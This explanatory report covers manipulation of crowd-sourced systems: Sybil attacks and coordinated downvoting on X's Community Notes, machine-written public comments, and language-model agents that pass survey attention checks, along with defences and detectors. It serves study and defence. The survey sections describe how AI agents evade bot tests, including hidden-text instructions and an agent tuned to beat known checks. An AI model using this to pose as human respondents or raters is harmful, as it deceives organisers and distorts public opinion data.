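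The paper describes the notes below the median as lower-quality based on their scores, but nobody checked whether they were accurate. At the time, 88 per cent of all notes had the status "needs more ratings", and some may have been correct but seen by too few people. The study therefore shows how many low-scoring notes an attacker could push through, but not how many of them would mislead readers.

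The measurement also leaves out what happens after a note appears. Displayed notes attract more ratings, and real contributors may vote a bad note down again, so the attacker would have to keep adding "helpful" ratings. However, the step-by-step search can miss a combination of ratings that works with fewer accounts. The researchers also gave every fake rater average leniency. An account with a record of harsh ratings would have more influence when it rated a note "helpful", because the model would have predicted a lower rating from it.

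### Why a "not helpful" rating can raise a score

In unusual cases, a "not helpful" rating raises a note's intercept. This happens when all of the note's raters are on one side of the viewpoint scale, so the intercept, which is the estimate at the centre of the scale, has to be extrapolated from their ratings.

Suppose four raters at −0.4 and four at −0.6 all rate a note 1. The best-fitting line through their ratings is flat, with a height of 1 at the centre. Then a rater at −1 rates the note 0. This pulls down the left end of the line, so the line slopes up to the right and its height at the centre rises to about 1.71. Because the rater furthest to the left gave the lowest rating, the fitted line predicts higher ratings from people further to the right.

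No real rating can exceed 1, and regularisation would keep the result much lower, but the direction of the change can be the same. Selvam and colleagues derive the conditions under which this happens. If the existing raters' positions average −0.5 and a newcomer's position is −1, a "not helpful" rating from the newcomer leaves the score higher than a "helpful" one would when the standard deviation of the existing positions is below about 0.5. For a newcomer at −0.4, the limit of the simulated accounts, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.2 even in the most favourable case.

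Selvam and colleagues consider this undesirable, since contributors expect a "not helpful" rating to count against a note. It probably has little effect on which notes X displays, because a separate rule requires "helpful" ratings from both sides of the centre. Under that rule, X would not show the note in this example, whatever its intercept.

### What an attack would cost

For a single note, Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost as

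cost = preparation + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of a rating).

Preparation means analysing the public data, which they estimate would cost close to nothing. X requires each contributor to verify a phone number from a trusted carrier, and a cheap prepaid plan in the United States costs about $3 a month. A rating takes about ten seconds, worth 5 cents at California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour. Ten ratings from ten accounts therefore cost

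$0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50.

Phone numbers account for $30 of the attacker's total cost. In the simpler formula *n* × *p*, *n* is ten identities and *p* is $3.05 per identity. A script could make the ratings almost free, but the total would hardly change.

An attacker would probably spend more than $30.50 on a first attempt. Accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate notes, and ten phone numbers would cost $180 if the attacker kept paying for them that long. The formula also includes the cost of ratings only on the target note and omits the work of giving each account a believable history. To respond to a post that is spreading today, an attacker would need to have started preparing months ago.

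Later attempts could be much cheaper because the attacker can reuse the accounts. If ten accounts pushed through 100 notes in one month, the phone numbers would still cost $30 and the ratings would cost $50, for a total of 80 cents per note. But reusing accounts makes them easier to detect. The researchers use the formula mainly to compare defences, so the exact total matters less than the finding that accounts are the main expense.

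### Asking contributors who did not choose the note

An attacker needs to be able to choose which notes the fake accounts rate. X normally allows this, because any contributor can rate any note. Selvam and colleagues considered letting only a random group of contributors rate each note, but this would prevent real people from rating most of the notes they come across.

X instead introduced *population-sample filtering*. Everyone can still rate any note, but X also asks some contributors for ratings through notifications and a feed labelled "Needs Your Help". The software calculates the note's intercept twice, once from all ratings and once from only the ratings X asked for. If the two intercepts differ by more than a set amount, X does not display the note as helpful.

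In the example above, five fake raters lifted the height at the centre from 0.50 to 0.75. If X had asked only the ten real raters for their opinions, the second calculation would still give 0.50, and the gap would show that something was wrong without the software having to identify the fake accounts.

If the sample is random, an attacker needs a great many fake accounts to get some into it. When each account has a 1 per cent chance of being asked about a particular note, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts to have ten in the sample on average, which raises the estimated cost from $30.50 to $3,000.50. Even then, the sample would include fewer than ten of them almost half the time. To be 95 per cent sure of at least ten, the attacker would need about 1,570 accounts. Organisers of citizens' assemblies rely on the same principle when they draw participants by lot.

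A government or a large company could easily afford $3,000, and some operators already control far more accounts than this. In 2026, X reported a suspected Chinese network of 200,000 fake accounts, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center*. Only 200 of them were posting about data centres, and X did not claim that any were Community Notes raters. To become raters, they would have needed verified phone numbers and six months without being caught. The filter makes an attack much harder for a hobbyist with ten accounts, but it is less of an obstacle to an operation of that size.

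The 1 per cent rate is the researchers' illustration, and they do not say what share of contributors X actually asks. They also don't report any test of the finished filter, so it is unknown how many attacks it would stop or how many good notes it would hold back. The multiplication by 100 depends on X choosing whom to ask at random, or at least in a way that attackers cannot influence.

The two scores may also differ for innocent reasons. During the Birdwatch pilot, most people rated notes they came across during normal use of Twitter, and Wojcik and colleagues point out that followers of a post's author were therefore more likely to rate notes on it. Those followers might genuinely see the note differently from the contributors X asked to rate it. If only a few of the contributors X asked reply, their score will also vary by chance.

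### X's other safeguards

The researchers tested only the core model. X's full system has several other checks, which work better against accounts that an attacker uses repeatedly than against ten accounts that act together once.

X uses anomaly detection to look for raters whose ratings match more often than independent people's would. It can discard the suspicious ratings or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change most. X later extended this check to coordination between note writers and raters. Social Media Today explained that the system would treat coordinated ratings as if they came from one user. This directly counters a Sybil attack, provided the system recognises the accounts as coordinated. Ten accounts that have rated only one note in common provide very little evidence of coordination, but the pattern becomes much clearer if they rate fifty more together.

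Another check recalculates each score without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. If the score then falls too low, the note needs more ratings before X will show it. This limits the influence of very active real people as well as fake accounts. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), an analysis of the ratings published between 2021 and 2025, found that a small minority of contributors supplied a disproportionate share of ratings and was considerably more polarised than the rest. An attacker who reuses the same accounts often enough will push them into this group.

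X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the centre, and sometimes more. This does little to stop an attacker who fakes viewpoints, since they already have accounts on both sides. Another rule raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 for notes that receive many critical tags, such as the one for missing or unreliable sources. Real contributors can therefore make an attack harder by tagging a note's faults, even if fake accounts outnumber them.

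### Giving reliable raters more weight

In the core model, everyone's rating affects the intercept equally once the software has accounted for leniency and viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to people whose ratings track the quality of notes. They multiply the note intercept by a number for each rater, *quality sensitivity*, which the software estimates along with everything else:

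predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + (quality sensitivity × note intercept) + (rater position × note position)

If someone's ratings are unrelated to a note's quality, their sensitivity is close to zero and they barely affect the score. The current model is the special case in which everyone's sensitivity is 1. There is no agreed list of good and bad notes, so the method has to estimate each person's sensitivity from how well their ratings match the quality scores it infers from everyone's ratings.

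Goyal and colleagues tested their method on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, it needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy. When they added simulated coordinated attacks to the real data, the targeted notes' scores moved substantially less under their method than under the current model.

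They claim this protection mainly against what they call naive attacks. A more patient attacker could have the accounts rate ordinary notes sensibly for months to gain a high sensitivity, then use it on one false note. The accounts in Selvam's simulation already needed a plausible history to acquire their positions, and part of that work might also give them a good reputation. Nobody seems to have tested the two methods against each other.

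Outside the core model, X already considers raters' records. An older copy of the Community Notes documentation describes giving more weight to contributors who are good at identifying which notes people with different viewpoints will find helpful. In general, only ratings made before a note receives its first verdict count towards this record. Otherwise, an account could build a good reputation by endorsing notes that had already succeeded.

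Both research teams doubt that a more detailed map of viewpoints would help, even though an attacker would have to imitate people's opinions on several subjects at once. Goyal and colleagues point out that a typical rater scores fewer than 1 per cent of all notes, which leaves little data for estimating several positions per person. Selvam and colleagues worry that the extra dimensions would capture differences in tone or humour, so that the model would reward agreement between people who like jokes and people who don't.

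### Speed and openness

Most ways of making an attack harder also delay genuine notes. X could raise the display threshold, demand more ratings or make contributors solve a puzzle before they vote, but each would slow the correction of a false post while people are sharing it. Stricter identity checks would exclude some honest contributors. Selvam and colleagues favour population-sample filtering because it avoids most of these problems, although any extra condition can still hold back a good note.

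Community Notes already has trouble correcting posts in time. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, linked a new scoring method that X began testing in November 2025 to criticism that Community Notes was slow. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that 93.1 per cent of the false claims it had found on X about the US midterm elections carried no note. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 13 of the posts had one, which implies that NewsGuard examined about 190. The report does not separate posts on which nobody had written a note from those whose notes were waiting for more ratings, so it can't show how much the safeguards contributed to the lack of notes.

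AI has made notes easier to write. X lets people openly run AI note writers, while humans still rate the notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes one such system and reports that even an accurate, neutrally worded correction might not win enough support for X to publish it. An attacker could use a language model to write any number of misleading notes, but X won't publish those either unless enough raters on both sides approve.

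Openness helps both attackers and defenders. X publishes its code and, after a 48-hour delay, the ratings, so anyone can estimate where raters stand and which notes are close to the threshold. The developers expected this from the start. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Jay Baxter, who also worked on Birdwatch and *Gaming Consensus*, said that a fully open system could not simply add up votes. Openness also let the Stanford researchers measure the weakness using real ratings, and let X release its new filter as part of the public code. Indicator used an analysis of notes on 84 tweets to expose a group that had worked to hide notes during the 2024 British election. There seems to be no comparable report of a group making a note appear by pretending to hold different viewpoints.

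X's remedy does not automatically protect other platforms. Meta has disclosed that it uses the same basic method, and in September 2026 it began testing its notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers access to its data or algorithms. Outsiders therefore cannot run the same test on those platforms or check whether either company has added a similar filter.

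## How a minority of raters can hide notes in Community Notes

Hiding an accurate note is easier than getting a misleading one displayed. X's scoring formula depends on approval from both sides, so getting a note displayed takes accounts that seem to hold opposing views, while an attacker can hide one by reducing approval on a single side. A hundred fake participants could block a consensus in the Polis example for the same reason.

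In the simplified version of the model, X displays a note when the fitted line reaches 0.74 at the centre. If 25 people on each side rate a note and 20 on each side find it helpful, the line is flat at 0.80 and the note appears. If five more accounts on one side then rate it "not helpful", approval on that side falls from 20/25 to 20/30, and the line's height at the centre drops to (0.80 + 0.67)/2, or about 0.73. The note disappears, although 40 of its 55 raters rated it helpful. Under a simple majority rule, it would take 30 hostile accounts to produce a tie.

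Five accounts would also be enough if their viewpoint were on the other side or in the middle, so someone who wants to hide a note doesn't need to fake a viewpoint. The number of accounts needed depends mostly on how far the note's approval exceeds what it needs to be shown. If all 50 people had liked the note, hiding it would take 28 accounts.

X chose this strictness to keep one camp from labelling the other's posts. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) describes notes that stayed hidden despite dozens of mostly positive ratings, because the support came from only one camp.

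### Simulated raters

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, a November 2025 preprint by five researchers at Indiana University, tested X's open-source code on simulated notes and raters, because nobody knows which real notes deserve display or which real raters are honest. The researchers gave each note a true helpfulness and slant, and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint. The simulated raters then rated notes according to these values, with some randomness. The researchers ran X's code on the ratings and compared the notes it published with the notes it should have published.

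They repeated this for more than 15,000 datasets. A typical one had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, or about 92 per note. The number of ratings per note and per rater followed the pattern in X's data from June 2025, as did the mix of "helpful" and "not helpful" verdicts.

A simulated note counted as helpful if its true helpfulness was above 0.40 and its slant was less than 0.5 from the centre, the same limits that the code applies to its estimates. The main results concern two error rates:

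- suppression rate = helpful notes left unpublished / all helpful notes
- pollution rate = unhelpful notes published / all published notes

The code made many errors even without attackers. In a small test where everyone rated every note, the suppression rate was 1.3 per cent and the pollution rate was 7 per cent. With realistic data, in which most raters see only a few notes, both rates were about 30 to 40 per cent in the most favourable setting. Many of the wrongly published notes must have been almost helpful enough to publish, because published notes were on average only about 1 per cent less helpful than the ideal selection.

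Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rated honestly on notes that did not deserve display and reversed their verdicts on notes that did. When about 12 per cent of raters were bad and always reversed their verdicts on deserving notes, both error rates reached 100 per cent. When bad raters reversed them only about 70 per cent of the time, they had to make up more than 20 per cent of raters to have the same effect. The exact threshold is uncertain because they ran only one dataset for each combination.

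The attack raises the pollution rate, the share of displayed notes that are unhelpful, by hiding helpful notes. If X displays 65 helpful and 35 unhelpful notes and an attacker hides the 65 helpful ones, the rate rises from 35 to 100 per cent without any new unhelpful notes. In the simulations, the proportion of all unhelpful notes that got published hardly changed.

An attacker with a political aim would hide only the notes that hurt one side. When the bad raters voted down only helpful notes with a particular slant, those notes began to be suppressed more than others at about 5 per cent bad raters, and suppression was complete at about 20 per cent. The share of targeted notes that the code published fell from about 20 per cent to about 1 per cent, while other notes were largely unaffected. Suppressing 90 per cent of the targeted notes took between 5 and 19 per cent bad raters, with fewer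 needed when the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side.

The raters that the preprint calls coordinated only follow the same rule, without exchanging messages or having a common owner. Sincere partisans who vote down every good note against their own party would produce the same ratings, so the simulations measure a weakness that real people can exploit as easily as fake accounts.

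### Why the filter for unreliable raters fails

X's code excludes raters whose verdicts too often differ from a note's final outcome. In the version that Truong and colleagues tested, at least two-thirds of a person's ratings had to match. The filter caught most bad raters when they made up less than about 10 per cent of all raters and misbehaved often enough to matter. Because they were so few, the good notes they voted down still appeared, and the mismatches counted against them.

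Once enough dishonest raters vote against a note to hide it, their votes match the outcome, and the honest raters who liked the note have a mismatch on their records. In the version with a political target, most of the raters the filter removed were honest.

Truong and colleagues attribute the breakdown to the filter's failure. Their supplementary results suggest that the filter matters less than this explanation implies, because switching it off left the error rates largely unchanged. Bad raters seem able to hide notes when there are enough of them to move the score, with or without a filter.

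Judging raters by their agreement with the outcome also affects honest people. X began tying contributors' privileges to such agreement in September 2022. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that raters with minority viewpoints then moved towards the majority. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to that of other raters. X relaxed its standard for a helpful note at around the same time, so the new rule may not explain all of these changes.

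Alimohammadi and colleagues propose instead giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable from their viewpoint, even if they usually disagree with the majority. Honest dissenters would keep their influence, but a disciplined attacker might too, because an account that always votes down one side's notes is very predictable.

### From the simulations to X

X's data contained about 1.15 million raters, so 12 per cent would be about 138,000 accounts. Phone numbers for them, at $3 each a month, would cost about $415,000 a month, and X would probably notice the accounts. Breaking the whole system this way looks unrealistic for anyone but a government or a very large operation.

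But the simulations chose bad raters at random and gave them random notes to rate, like everyone else. On a note with 92 ratings, a 12 per cent share means about 11 hostile ratings. A real attacker can direct every account to the notes that matter, so a few dozen accounts might have the same effect on selected notes as 138,000 would have across the whole platform. Truong and colleagues did not simulate this kind of attack. They also assumed that bad raters knew exactly which notes were helpful. A real attacker has to guess, although seeing a note on display is a good clue.

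The preprint reports a test of the core formula, the publication limits and the filter for unreliable raters, but not of X's anomaly detection or the check that recalculates scores without the most active raters. Anomaly detection could help a good deal against coordinated downvotes.

Population-sample filtering, X's newer defence against fake support, can keep a bad note off the site, but it can't restore a good note that hostile raters have hidden. Nor can the rule requiring a minimum number of "helpful" ratings from each side, which only gives X another reason to withhold a note.

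X does not seem to have published a reply to the study. Indicator cited the preprint in a report on a suspected real case and asked X about the case, but X did not answer.

### Five accounts in the 2024 British election

That case involved 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party and its candidates. Indicator found five contributor accounts that rated down 97 per cent of the corrective notes on these tweets. The accounts also regularly wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which argue that a post isn't misleading, and sometimes used identical text. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. Corrective notes on the 84 tweets lost their "helpful" status more often than usual.

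The matching text is good evidence that the accounts worked together. It doesn't show whether one person ran all five or five party supporters shared their wording in a group chat. Only the first would be a Sybil attack. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and neither the Conservative nor the Labour press office answered its questions. Some of the accounts' arguments against notes were sound.

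It is also uncertain whether the five accounts caused the notes to disappear. In the simplified example, five hostile ratings could push a note with 50 other ratings below the threshold, but only because it was already close. Other people were rating the same notes during an election campaign, and many presumably disliked corrections to their own party's posts. An analyst could test the five accounts' effect on each note by scoring it again without their ratings.

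A Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra openly asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The note had reached "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost that status after about 24 hours. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found this appeal and at least twenty others like it, from this channel and one other. Nobody knows how many subscribers acted on the request, but an identity check would not have stopped any who were real people with one account each.

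### How often notes disappear anyway

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed notes from November 2022 to July 2024. Of the 43,782 notes that X displayed, 13,202 (about 30%) later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. An investigator who finds a group voting against ten displayed notes should therefore expect about three to disappear even if the group's votes had no effect.

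It is less clear which notes the British case should be compared with. Notes on political posts and on posts by verified accounts with many followers were more likely to disappear than others, and Sunak's tweets belong to both groups. But notes on right-leaning authors' posts were less likely to disappear than notes on left-leaning authors' posts, which suggests a lower rate for Sunak, a Conservative.

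Displaying a note changes how people rate it. Chuai and colleagues compared ratings in the four hours before each note appeared with those in the four hours after. Ratings arrived 39 per cent faster as soon as the note went up, and 90 per cent faster for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were positive. People who usually rated like the note's author became more supportive, while those who usually rated the opposite way became more hostile. The second group supplied only 8 per cent of the ratings in those eight hours, but X's formula is sensitive to this kind of disagreement.

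When the researchers reran the scoring code without the hostile group, the scores of vanished notes rose the most. They conclude that notes disappear mainly because of partisan or strategic rating and less because of poor quality. The claim about partisan or strategic rating is well supported, though removing a note's harshest critics would raise almost any score. The claim that poor quality matters less relies largely on earlier findings that X's formula selects good notes. Chance must also play a part, because X displays a note as soon as its score crosses the threshold, and a score based on a few early ratings can cross it by luck and then fall back.

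Chuai and colleagues say that their data cannot separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. Ordinary disagreement can persist even against strong evidence. In 2026, raters could not agree on a note about a false rumour about votes for the Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt, although county records contradicted the rumour and a federal prosecutor had looked into it and found nothing. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, blames polarised raters and doesn't suggest an attack.

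Truong and colleagues suggest that X could look for a sudden fall in the number of published notes that criticise one party. This requires knowing which party each note criticises, and the code's estimates of a note's slant become much less accurate when there are many bad raters. A real change in opinion could also cause such a fall. Repeated joint voting, which X's anomaly detection already looks for, is more useful evidence, especially if the accounts rate the same notes within minutes of each other.

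### AI writers and human raters

X has allowed software to write notes since July 2025. Anyone with a verified phone number and email address who isn't already a contributor can create an AI note writer, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. According to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*, developers may use any technology, the software has to earn the right to publish through its contributions, and X labels its notes as AI-written. Most of the operators are anonymous, but the accounts are not synthetic participants because nobody presents them as people.

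An AI writer can propose notes only on posts that enough users have flagged. X's developer documentation lists functions for finding those posts, checking a draft and submitting it, but none for rating notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (September 2026) confirms that every note still depends on human raters. Parts of the documentation seem out of date. X's quickstart guide says that all submissions must be tests hidden from the public, but AI notes have appeared on the site for about a year.

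AI writers' share of displayed notes has grown quickly. Purnell counted 24 AI writers active between September 2025 and March 2026. They wrote 7.4 per cent of all notes and 13.9 per cent of those displayed. According to Indicator, eight AI writers produced 50.3 per cent of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note writer on X for three months and published 1,614 notes. Raters on the left, right and centre all gave these notes a higher share of "helpful" ratings than they gave human notes, and the gap was largest in the centre.

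Software can write far more notes than volunteers can rate. X's documentation allows 250 submissions a day. If that limit applies to each account, the 27 AI writers enrolled in March could have submitted 6,750 notes a day, compared with about 2,000 from humans. They submitted only a few hundred. Purnell found that it took 304 ratings to produce one displayed AI note and 908 to produce one displayed human note, so good AI notes use raters' time well. Large numbers of poor ones would spread the same raters over more notes, and it takes fewer hostile accounts to hide a note that has fewer ratings. Li and Bakker's AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes on the same posts, mainly because they arrived later.

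In a related feature, Collaborative Notes, ratings also affect a note's wording. A language model drafts the note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the software revises the draft after a "not helpful" verdict (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). A group that voted together might therefore be able to weaken a note as well as hide it, although nobody seems to have reported this.

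Most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict, and software could supply the missing ones. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which Keith Coleman and Jay Baxter of X co-wrote, proposes that humans and models both write notes but only humans rate them. When a left-leaning and a right-leaning contributor both find a note helpful, X learns something about how people with different views receive it. If one model rated the note twice, imitating each side in turn, X would learn only what the model predicts people would think.

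Those predictions might often be right, but the same mistake could appear on both sides, and X's formula would count it as agreement across the divide. Developers could also tune their AI writers to score well with the model that grades them. Chuai and colleagues suggest a more limited role, in which a language model helps people assess a note in a structured way. People would still cast the votes, though a popular assistant could push many votes in the same direction.

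X's division of labour covers only software that developers openly enrol. A contributor with an ordinary account can already ask a chatbot how to rate a note, or have a script submit ratings, and the published rating would look the same as one the contributor chose and entered unaided.

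## Detecting machine-made comments and respondents

In October 2019, Max Weiss submitted 1,001 machine-written comments to a US government website to find out whether it would accept fake comments in bulk and whether people could later tell them from real ones. The consultation was about Idaho's request for a waiver from federal rules so that it could make recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, report on their work. Weiss's comments made up 55.3 per cent of the 1,810 in the consultation.

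### The Idaho experiment

For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year. He trained it further on comments about similar waivers in 17 other states, then used it to generate about 179,000 new comments. He read 2,082 of these and submitted the more coherent and relevant half. GPT-2 is now obsolete, and with a current model he could probably have skipped the training and most of the manual selection.

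Weiss then recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site where people do small online jobs for pay. He kept the 108 who correctly sorted at least five of six obvious examples. Each judged 20 comments from a pool of 100, half of which were his machine-made ones. On average they got 49.63 per cent right, about the same as guessing. They judged 69 per cent of the machine-made comments to be human, compared with 67 per cent of the comments from other people.

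The test was harder than an official's job in some ways. Weiss had already removed the clumsiest comments, the rest were short, and the judges spent about 13.5 seconds on each. A slower reader who knows Medicaid might do better. But *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites other research with a similar result, in which people recognised AI text only 50 to 52 per cent of the time, and describes automated detectors as unreliable on short texts.

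Several of the fake comments claimed personal experience. One came from an invented physician who warned that the waiver would harm vulnerable people, and every judge who saw it thought a human had written it.

Weiss had put a code in each comment so that the agency could identify it. On the first working day after the consultation closed, he told the agency what he had done and withdrew all 1,001 comments.

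### An AI survey respondent

Survey companies insert attention checks, such as a question that tells respondents which answer to pick, to catch careless people and simple bots. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) that a language model can pass nearly all of these checks.

Westwood's synthetic respondent used o4-mini, an OpenAI model. For each survey it was given an age, income, education, party and home state, and it kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. Westwood ran 20 attention checks 300 times each, and the model failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. It also declined 97.7 per cent of the tasks meant to expose machines by asking for something most people can't do, such as reciting the US Constitution word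 for word.

A completed survey cost about 5 cents in model fees, and a typical survey might pay $1.50. Westwood considered this profit a more immediate danger than political sabotage, but he also calculated how many fake respondents sabotage would require. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead.

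That range is low mainly because the race was close. A candidate who leads by one percentage point among 1,600 people is ahead by 16 people, so 17 fake respondents for the other side would reverse the lead. A lead that small is within the poll's margin of error. Westwood's other figure is more worrying because 55 to 97 fakes would have put the trailing candidate ahead by more than the margin of error. The model fees for 97 surveys come to $4.85, but the attacker would also need 97 accounts that the survey company invites to take part. Westwood thought polls that recruit people by postal address were probably immune.

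To save time, Westwood fed most of the questions straight to the model instead of having it operate a survey page, though he showed separately that it could complete a survey in a browser. The 99.8 per cent figure therefore measures the quality of the answers, not whether the agent's typing, account history or internet connection would have revealed that it was a machine.

### What survey researchers and companies replied

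In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected mainly that Westwood had conflated people who use a chatbot to help with answers, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that remain undetected in a managed panel for months. He had shown only that an agent can complete a survey from a link. An agent in a panel would also have to build a credible history while the company monitored its devices and habits.

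This is a fair limit on his finding. Their complaint that he withheld his code is weaker, because he offers the analysis code in his manuscript and withholds only the scripts that submit answers. PNAS, the journal that had published Westwood's paper, rejected their letter in May 2026. One of the five works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

Companies that sell survey responses mostly accepted that such agents were possible but disputed how common they were. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) argued that solutions were available. In *AI agent debate open letter by CEO Phelim Bradley*, Prolific's chief executive called the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" for now, but added that the capability was real and would improve.

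Bradley was relying on *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint that Prolific had funded. Its researchers recruited 5,200 respondents through 10 platforms. Prolific's detector flagged 11 to 16 per cent of those from MTurk and at most 1 per cent elsewhere. The flagged responses were poor, like those of old scripted bots, while real AI agents that took the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure.

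In a trial before the main survey, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). With only 124 people, the true false-flag rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The main survey gives a tighter limit. If the detector flagged at most 1 per cent of respondents on most platforms, its false-flag rate on those platforms can't have been much higher than that.

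Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody could check how many agents Prolific's detector had missed, because Prolific had not let outside researchers use it.

### A test with a human baseline

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their tests and data, and compared online respondents with 211 people who took the survey in front of a research assistant. More than 16 per cent of these known humans failed some of the 12 tests. Without this comparison, a researcher might have mistaken many confused people for AI agents.

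Five tests separated humans from agents well. One checked typing rhythm and pasting, and another set tasks that are easy for software but hard for people. Two hid an instruction in transparent text that software reads but people don't see. The fifth was reCAPTCHA, Google's bot test. Zhang and colleagues flagged anyone who failed at least one of the five.

The flags give an estimate of how many agents there were. If a detector catches a share *d* of fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of real people, then

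share of fakes ≈ (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

In the last column below, *d* is 100 per cent because the five tests caught every commercial agent that ran unaided, and *f* is 2.4 per cent, the share of known humans who failed the tests.

| Where respondents came from | Flagged | Estimated share of agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In person | 2.4% | 0% |
| Prolific | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6% |
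| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% | 18% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 40% |

These estimates are probably too high, because some people at home will have failed a test by looking things up or pasting text, which they wouldn't do with an assistant watching. The samples were also small, between 76 and 205 people on each platform, and Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the known humans. Even so, both studies found MTurk far worse than Prolific.

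Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that could beat the tests. Six experts who knew nothing about the survey's contents failed every time. One who knew the tests fully and could practise on them built an agent that the typing, task and hidden-text tests never caught, though it did not attempt reCAPTCHA. The agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finished in 8.2, and each run cost $6.23, while the payment was $1.

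Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody would use such an agent to earn money. That is reassuring for paid surveys but much less so for politics, where the attacker wants to change the result and doesn't need to make a profit. At $6.23 a run, 97 fake respondents would cost about $600. Adding 500 fakes to a consultation of 1,000 people could lift support from 40 to 60 per cent and would cost about $3,100, plus the price of their accounts.

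Detection worked while the tests were secret and collapsed once someone could study them. An organiser who reuses the same tests gives attackers time to learn them, so Zhang and colleagues recommend varying them.

### Signals that remain when each text looks human

Anomaly detection compares accounts with one another instead of judging each one alone. Someone running 500 accounts then has to make them look independent as well as human, which takes more work. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates influence campaigns, gives another reason to look beyond the text: real people may post AI content that a campaign has written centrally, and artificial accounts may behave like ordinary ones for long periods.

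**Near-duplicates in meaning.** Clustering comments by meaning, as Jeff Kao did with the net neutrality templates, can also work on AI text. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo, 2025), GPT-4 wrote comments in the style of Reddit users who discussed the 2016 US election. The researchers could not easily tell these from real comments by reading samples. But when they mapped the comments by meaning, the real and artificial ones formed separate clusters, and the artificial ones clustered further by the instructions GPT-4 had been given.

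Cirulli and colleagues used GPT-4, an old model, on a setting that makes its output less varied, so fake comments from newer models may be harder to separate from real ones. They also knew which comments were fake when they drew the map. An organiser has only unlabelled points, and a separate cluster could come from a bot operator or from the members of a nurses' union.

**Machine-made personas can vary too little as a group.** The written answers of Westwood's synthetic respondents shared little wording, with an average similarity of about 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical. But none of the personas under 30 owned a home, while 94.3 per cent of those over 65 did. The lack of any young homeowners was implausible, even though each answer was believable on its own. The artificial Reddit users also varied too little. They almost never criticised the candidate their forum supported, although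 11 per cent of the real users they imitated in Hillary Clinton's forum, and 22 per cent in Donald Trump's, had a record of doing so.

An organiser can compare participants with a census or an earlier survey to see which kinds of people are missing. This comparison is weaker for an open consultation, because volunteers are not typical of the population. An attacker can also use the same census to make fake personas match the population.

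**Arrival times and shared infrastructure.** Weiss's first 897 comments came from one internet address in just over three days, about 285 a day, while real commenters averaged 26 a day. Anyone who looked would have noticed either pattern, even though the texts themselves did not stand out. The website, or a company that delivers its pages, eventually blocked the address, but Weiss sent the remaining 104 comments from other addresses without trouble.

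To find accounts that repeatedly act together, X looks for raters whose ratings match too often. If a site has 10,000 items and two people each rate 100 of them at random, they will have one item in common on average, so a pair with 30 in common deserves a closer look. But people don't choose items at random. Two football fans will often rate the same posts, so their overlap should be compared with that of other football fans.

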